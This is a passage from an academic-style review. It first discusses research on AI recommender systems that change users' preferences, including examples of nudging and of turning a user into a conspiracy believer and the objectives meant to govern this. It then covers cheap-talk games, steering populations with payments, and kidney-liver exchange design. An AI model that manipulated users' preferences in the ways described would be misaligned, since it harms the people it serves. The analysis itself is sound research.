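This caution is sometimes unwelcome. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates the nudges now but would be glad of them once she started exercising. Her numbers are exactly the same as Bob's, so under ParetoUD the trainer doesn't nudge her. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, and no objective based only on the numbers can do both. This seems to be the paper's most important argument, because it also applies to objectives that nobody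 has thought of yet.

### Objections and later work

A defender of real-time reward could argue that, if the scores are right, Bob is better off as a believer, and the example seems bad only because people dislike conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes scores from different versions of Bob are comparable and that it makes sense to add them up over time. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. The reply is weaker on the second because the paper's own objectives also add up scores.

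The comparability problem is serious, and it resembles the zero-point problem with cautious rankings under DPL. If we subtract 100 from both of the believer's scores, conspiracy theories are worth 0 to him and their absence is worth −200. None of his choices would change, but real-time reward would now favour leaving Bob alone, however many steps there are. ParetoUD doesn't have this problem, because each version of Bob uses only his own scale to compare a policy with doing nothing.

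The defender might also say that if Bob really minded becoming a believer, his −100 penalty should be larger when more steps remain. Carroll and colleagues answer that the believer could then raise his scores too, and each would keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's forever.

A more technical objection is that the DR-MDP is unnecessary because an ordinary MDP could include the person's cognitive state in its description of the world. The paper proves that any DR-MDP can be converted into an ordinary MDP once someone has chosen an objective. But choosing the objective is the hard part, and the ordinary model has no terms for discussing how to make that choice.

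Several of the objectives use "doing nothing" as a baseline, but this is hard to define for a recommender system, which has to show people something. In the clickbait example, the paper counts showing news as doing nothing, a choice it calls somewhat arbitrary. The examples use invented numbers and assume that the system knows exactly how people will change, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would.

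Later work has looked for a middle ground between banning influence and allowing all of it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may change someone's preferences, compared with how they would develop under a baseline policy. These limits would allow a tutor's influence, but they still require a baseline, and a limit on distance alone would treat Bob and Diana alike.

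*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral preferences shifted over time. It argues that an AI system should treat these changes differently depending on how they come about, following some, such as those that come from thinking a question through, and perhaps ignoring others. The study also found that AI performance differed significantly between categories of participants, so a method that suits people with steady views may fail those who are still making up their minds.

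Carroll and colleagues suggested that their model could also describe a society whose values change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies such change in whole populations, examining how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, differences between people and the structure of their social networks.

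## Communication, incentives and organ exchange

In the robotics papers, people show what they want by how they move. Misleading someone with words takes less effort than misleading them with movement, so a listener has more reason to doubt what people say. Siththaranjan's work in economics is mostly about people who have information that others need and who may benefit from hiding it.

### When talk is informative

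Cheap talk is communication that doesn't directly affect either side's payoff and that the listener cannot check. In the standard model, a sender learns the state of the world, a fact that matters to both sides, and sends a message. A receiver, who knows only how likely each state is, then chooses an action. The two are in equilibrium when neither could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides, that cheap talk always has a "babbling" equilibrium. The receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to make messages informative, and the receiver loses nothing by ignoring them. An equilibrium is informative if the receiver's action depends on the message.

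In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's classic 1982 model, both sides want a higher action when the state is higher, but the sender is biased. Communication works only if the bias is small. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025), in *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, drop the assumption that the two sides' preferred actions rise and fall together. For example, a shopper may want a new product if it suits their taste, while the seller wants to sell it if it is cheap to supply. They describe the March 2025 draft as work in progress.

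They start with two actions, B and N, and assume that neither side is ever indifferent and that no single action is best for the receiver in every state. An informative equilibrium is then possible only if both sides prefer B in at least one state and both prefer N in at least one other. In the proof, the sender always prefers one of the two actions and sends whichever message makes that action more likely, so there are in effect only two messages, "B" and "N". If there is no state in which both sides prefer B, a receiver who hears "B" knows that N is better for them and picks N.

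Some agreement is necessary, but it may not be enough. The draft has an example with three equally likely states, where each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's:

| State | Receiver picks B | Receiver picks N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | ε, 0 | 0, ε |

The sender and receiver agree in states 1 and 2. In state 3 the sender wants B and the receiver wants N, so the sender says "B" in both state 1 and state 3. A receiver who hears "B" thinks those two states are equally likely, so picking B is worth 0.5 on average and picking N is worth ε/2.

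With ε = 0.5, N is worth only 0.25, so the receiver follows the message. On average the receiver gets 0.67 and the sender 0.83, compared with 0.5 and 0.33 if the receiver ignored the messages and always picked N. With ε = 2, N is worth 1, so the receiver picks N even after hearing "B", and no informative equilibrium exists. The threshold is ε = 1. Raising ε changes the stakes in state 3 but not either player's ranking of the actions. Kamada and Siththaranjan prove that communication is guaranteed to be possible whatever the stakes only if the sender and receiver agree in every state.

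A sender who could make a binding promise would do better. With ε = 2, suppose the sender promises to say "B" only half the time in state 3. State 1 is then twice as likely as state 3 after "B", and both actions give the receiver an average payoff of 0.67, so the receiver has no reason not to follow the message. The sender's average payoff rises from 0.33 to 1. Without the binding promise, the sender would say "B" every time in state 3, and the receiver would ignore the message. Economists call the version with commitment Bayesian persuasion.

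The draft compares cheap talk with three methods that involve a third party. In arbitration the third party decides for the receiver, in mediation it recommends an action, and in negotiation it organises the conversation. When there are two possible actions, the sender's best outcome gives both sides the same payoffs under all three methods as under cheap talk.

### More than two actions

With three or more actions, the agreement condition no longer works. In the following game, again with the sender's payoff first, the two sides rank the actions in exactly opposite orders in every state:

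| State | Probability | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |

An informative equilibrium exists all the same. The sender uses one message in state 1, another in state 3, and either with equal probability in state 2. The receiver answers the first message by tossing a coin between L and R, and the second by choosing C. Each side gets 2.25 on average, compared with 2 under babbling. (The draft prints 2.75, which seems to be a slip.)

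This works because the two sides agree on when the coin toss is better than the compromise, C. The coin toss is worth 2 to each of them in every state, while C is worth 1 to both in state 1 and 3 to both in state 3. Both therefore prefer the coin toss in state 1 and C in state 3, and the messages convey only this shared preference. Wolitzky lists zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, among those in which talk is never informative. This game is not zero-sum, so the two sides can share an interest even though they rank the single actions in opposite orders.

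Kamada and Siththaranjan show that when rankings are completely opposed, any informative equilibrium must be vague in this way, with no message revealing the state and the receiver sometimes randomising. If there are only two states, the receiver gains nothing from such an equilibrium. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows that randomising can also be inefficient, meaning that another arrangement would help one side without hurting the other. Under the paper's assumptions, this is true of any cheap talk that changes what the receiver does when the sender wants the same action in every state, like a salesperson on commission.

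The results about who benefits also change. With two actions, if any informative equilibrium exists, there is one in which the receiver does what the sender wants in every state. With three, the sender's favourite action may be one that the receiver would never choose. Communication can also leave the sender worse off than babbling. A receiver who listens may choose one of two extreme actions instead of a safe middle one. In some states, the sender may find both extremes terrible but have no message that would get the receiver to choose the middle action.

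### Steering a crowd with payments

In *Social Planning with the Replicator Dynamics*, Siththaranjan and Tomlin study a planner who changes people's payoffs instead of asking for information. Siththaranjan's CV lists the paper as under revision at IEEE Control Systems Letters, but according to Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, the journal published it in 2025.

The replicator dynamics come from models of natural selection. Strategies that do better than average spread, here because people copy others who did well. If θ(s) is the share of people using strategy s, u(s) is its payoff and ū is the average payoff, then

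rate of change of θ(s) = θ(s) × (u(s) − ū).

The planner has a target share p(s) for each strategy, and pays or charges everyone who uses strategy s the same amount k(s). The payments have to add up to zero across the population at every moment. The paper's solution, a standard technique from control theory, amounts to

k(s) = λ(p(s) − θ(s))/θ(s) − (u(s) − ū).

The first part pushes the strategy's share towards the target, and the second cancels any advantage the strategy already has. The distance from the target then shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), so the planner can set the speed by choosing λ.

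Suppose 80% of drivers use a main road that is worth 1 to each of them, and 20% use a back road worth 0. The planner wants an even split and sets λ = 1. Main-road drivers pay 0.575 each and back-road drivers receive 2.3 each, which balances because there are four times as many payers. After one unit of time, the main road's share falls to about 61%. The payments shrink as the split evens out, but main-road drivers keep paying 0.5 each at the target, since without the charge people would drift back to the main road.

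The method works for any starting point and target in which every strategy has some users. Users can't copy a strategy that nobody uses, and a strategy with very few users needs very large payments because the formula divides by θ(s). Doubling λ halves the time it takes to get close to the target but roughly doubles the paper's upper bound on the total cost, measured by squared payments. In a simulation with three parallel roads of different speeds, the distribution of traffic moved in a straight line to an even split from each of three starting points.

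The planner has to know everyone's payoffs, which Siththaranjan and Tomlin acknowledge is a serious limitation outside data-rich settings like traffic. They prove that if the payoff estimates are off by at most ε, the population still ends up within about ε/λ of the target. They also claim that the population reaches the target exactly if λ is greater than ε, but this seems too strong. If the main road in the example is actually worth 1.1 and the planner believes it is worth 1, traffic settles at about 52.5%, not 50%.

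### Paired kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a willing donor, such as a friend or relative, whose blood or tissue type is incompatible with theirs. By blood type, O donors can give to anyone, A donors to A and AB patients, B donors to B and AB patients, and AB donors only to AB patients. If a type A patient has a type B donor and a type B patient has a type A donor, neither donor can give to their own patient, but the two pairs can swap donors. Surgeons in South Korea carried out the first such exchange in 1991.

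Hospitals usually perform the operations at the same time, because nobody can force a donor to go ahead once the donor's own patient has a kidney. A two-way swap requires four simultaneous operations and a three-way swap requires six, so programmes keep exchanges small. Kidney exchange is a standard problem in market design because no money changes hands and the matches depend on what patients and donors report.

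### Patients with several donors

Some patients have more than one willing donor and care which one donates, for example because one is the family's only earner. Exchange programmes often accept several donors per patient but tend not to ask for a ranking, which can reward patients for hiding donors. Siththaranjan's June 2025 draft, *Kidney Exchange with Multiple Donors*, describes a patient who could take part in a three-way swap with their second-choice donor. If the patient doesn't mention that donor, the programme's best remaining option may be a two-way swap with the first-choice donor, so the patient gains but someone else loses a transplant.

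The draft's goal is a rule that is strategy-proof (nobody gains by misreporting their preferences), is efficient (no other set of swaps would help someone without hurting anyone else), and leaves nobody with a result they like less than staying out. Annotators who misreport their preferences to influence a reward model create a similar problem, but in organ exchange the rule can use the structure of blood types.

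Siththaranjan proves that when only two-way swaps are allowed, no rule has all three properties in every case. The draft's proof uses four patients and overlooks one possible swap, but a complete argument can be made with the same four patients. Ivan, Jan and Kim have type O blood, and each has a type A donor and a type O donor. Lee has type A blood and a type O donor. Only Lee can receive a kidney from a type A donor.

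1. Suppose Ivan, Jan and Kim will each use only their A donor. Only one of them can swap with Lee, say Ivan.
2. Now suppose Ivan prefers his O donor but would accept using the A donor. He must still get a swap, or he would pretend to be as he was in step 1. Jan and Kim refuse to use their O donors, so Ivan swaps with Lee, and they get nothing.
3. Suppose Jan would also accept using his O donor as a second choice. If the rule now let him swap his A donor with Lee, the Jan of step 2 would pretend to be flexible. So Ivan and Jan must swap O donors, and Kim swaps with Lee. By the same reasoning, if Kim is flexible and Jan is not, Ivan swaps with Kim, and Jan with Lee.
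4. Finally, suppose Jan and Kim are both flexible. One of them has to use an O donor, and whichever it is would do better by claiming to be inflexible.

A three-way swap removes this conflict. In step 2, Ivan's O donor can give to Jan, Jan's A donor to Lee, and Lee's donor to Ivan. Jan gets a kidney through his favourite donor without having to be flexible, so the rule can give him priority over Kim. If Kim then claims to be inflexible, she gets nothing.

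The draft's general rule uses another three-way swap. An O patient's A donor gives to an A patient, whose B donor gives to a B patient, whose O donor gives to the O patient. The A and B patients could have swapped on their own, but including the O patient adds a transplant. The rule makes the easiest matches first. O patients with A or B donors, who are numerous and hard to match, then take turns in a fixed order choosing the best remaining swap.

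Siththaranjan proves that this rule has all three properties under three assumptions: there are no AB patients, some O patients with A or B donors are always left over, and at least two patients of each other blood type have a favourite donor who shares their type. The first assumption excludes about 4% of the US population, though Siththaranjan estimates in the draft that the figure is less than 1% after accounting for how rarely AB patients need an exchange. The model also assumes that patients don't mind whose kidney they receive, as long as it is compatible.

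In simulations with US data, the rule produced about 5 to 20% more transplants than a baseline in which every patient brought only their favourite donor, when at least 60% of patients had more than one donor. The draft gives the number of patients as 200 in one place and 300 in another. The baseline maximised the number of transplants using full knowledge of everyone's preferences, which gave it an advantage over the new rule. But some patients in real programmes bring several donors, so the gain over a real programme could be smaller.

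### Swapping kidneys for livers

A living donor can also give part of a liver. In *Multi-Organ Exchange*, John Dickerson and Tuomas Sandholm proposed letting patient-donor pairs trade a kidney for part of a liver, and treated this mainly as a problem of computing the best set of swaps. One pair later read about the idea and took part in such a swap. Siththaranjan's *Multi-Modal Paired Exchange* adds incentives to the analysis. The August 2025 draft, labelled "Preliminary and Incomplete", was accepted to the Stony Brook game theory conference.

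The model assumes that everyone ranks the kinds of donation by medical risk. Studies cited in the draft put a donor's risk of death at about 0.03% for a kidney, 0.1% for the left lobe of the liver and 0.4 to 0.5% for the right lobe. What the programme doesn't know is how much risk each pair will accept. For kidneys and livers, the proposed rule has three steps, all using two-way swaps:

1. Match as many kidney pairs with each other as possible.
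2. Match the remaining kidney pairs whose donors would give part of a liver with liver pairs.
3. Match the remaining liver pairs with each other.

Kidney pairs gain nothing by pretending to refuse liver donation, because under the rule they become liver donors only after their chances of a kidney-for-kidney swap are gone. Liver pairs get their safest option first, since their donors give a kidney in step 2. The rule is also stable, meaning that no group of pairs could all do better by swapping among themselves. Siththaranjan includes this condition because hospitals sometimes match their easy cases internally and send only the hard ones to a shared exchange.

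The draft also proves more generally that if each organ has its own exchange with an efficient, strategy-proof and stable rule, a designer can join the exchanges in order of risk and keep those properties. The designer could then add an exchange for a new kind of transplant, such as living pancreas donation, without redesigning the others.

According to another part of the draft, a satisfactory two-way rule exists if each patient has two kidney donors and everyone prefers the medically safer one. The impossibility result for Ivan, Jan and Kim depends on their ranking their donors differently and privately. For liver exchange with two donors per patient, even a shared ranking isn't enough to guarantee a satisfactory rule, because livers must also match in size.

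Siththaranjan estimates from simulations based on South Korean data that combining the kidney and liver exchanges would lead to 10 to 20% more transplants under reasonable conditions. Across all the settings, the increase ranged from about 8 to 25%. With 200 kidney pairs, about 39 liver pairs and half the donors willing to give part of a liver, the average number of patients receiving a transplant rose from 66 to 78. About eight of the extra patients needed kidneys and three needed livers. These simulations allowed only left-lobe donation and assumed that tissue type never prevented a swap between different pairs.

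The draft proves that combining the exchanges in this way never reduces the number of transplants. But some donors who previously could not help a kidney patient can now do so only through a riskier operation, while the donor on the other side has a safer one. Siththaranjan raises this as an ethical concern but does not resolve it. Donors may also not share the same risk ranking, since some might prefer to give part of a liver, which grows back, than a kidney, which doesn't. If pairs can rank the options however they like, no two-way rule is efficient, strategy-proof and acceptable to everyone who takes part. Even with a shared ranking, no strategy-proof rule can always maximize the number of transplants without forcing unwanted donations.

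Siththaranjan's CV lists two more projects in progress on kidney exchange, one with Haluk Ergin and Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey on participation, and one with Ergin on combining two-way swaps with chains of donations. Siththaranjan is also working with Tomlin on differential games, which unfold in continuous time, and on feedback control that gives people a reason to be honest. A further project, listed without a co-author, is on stable matching in which uncertainty is resolved gradually.
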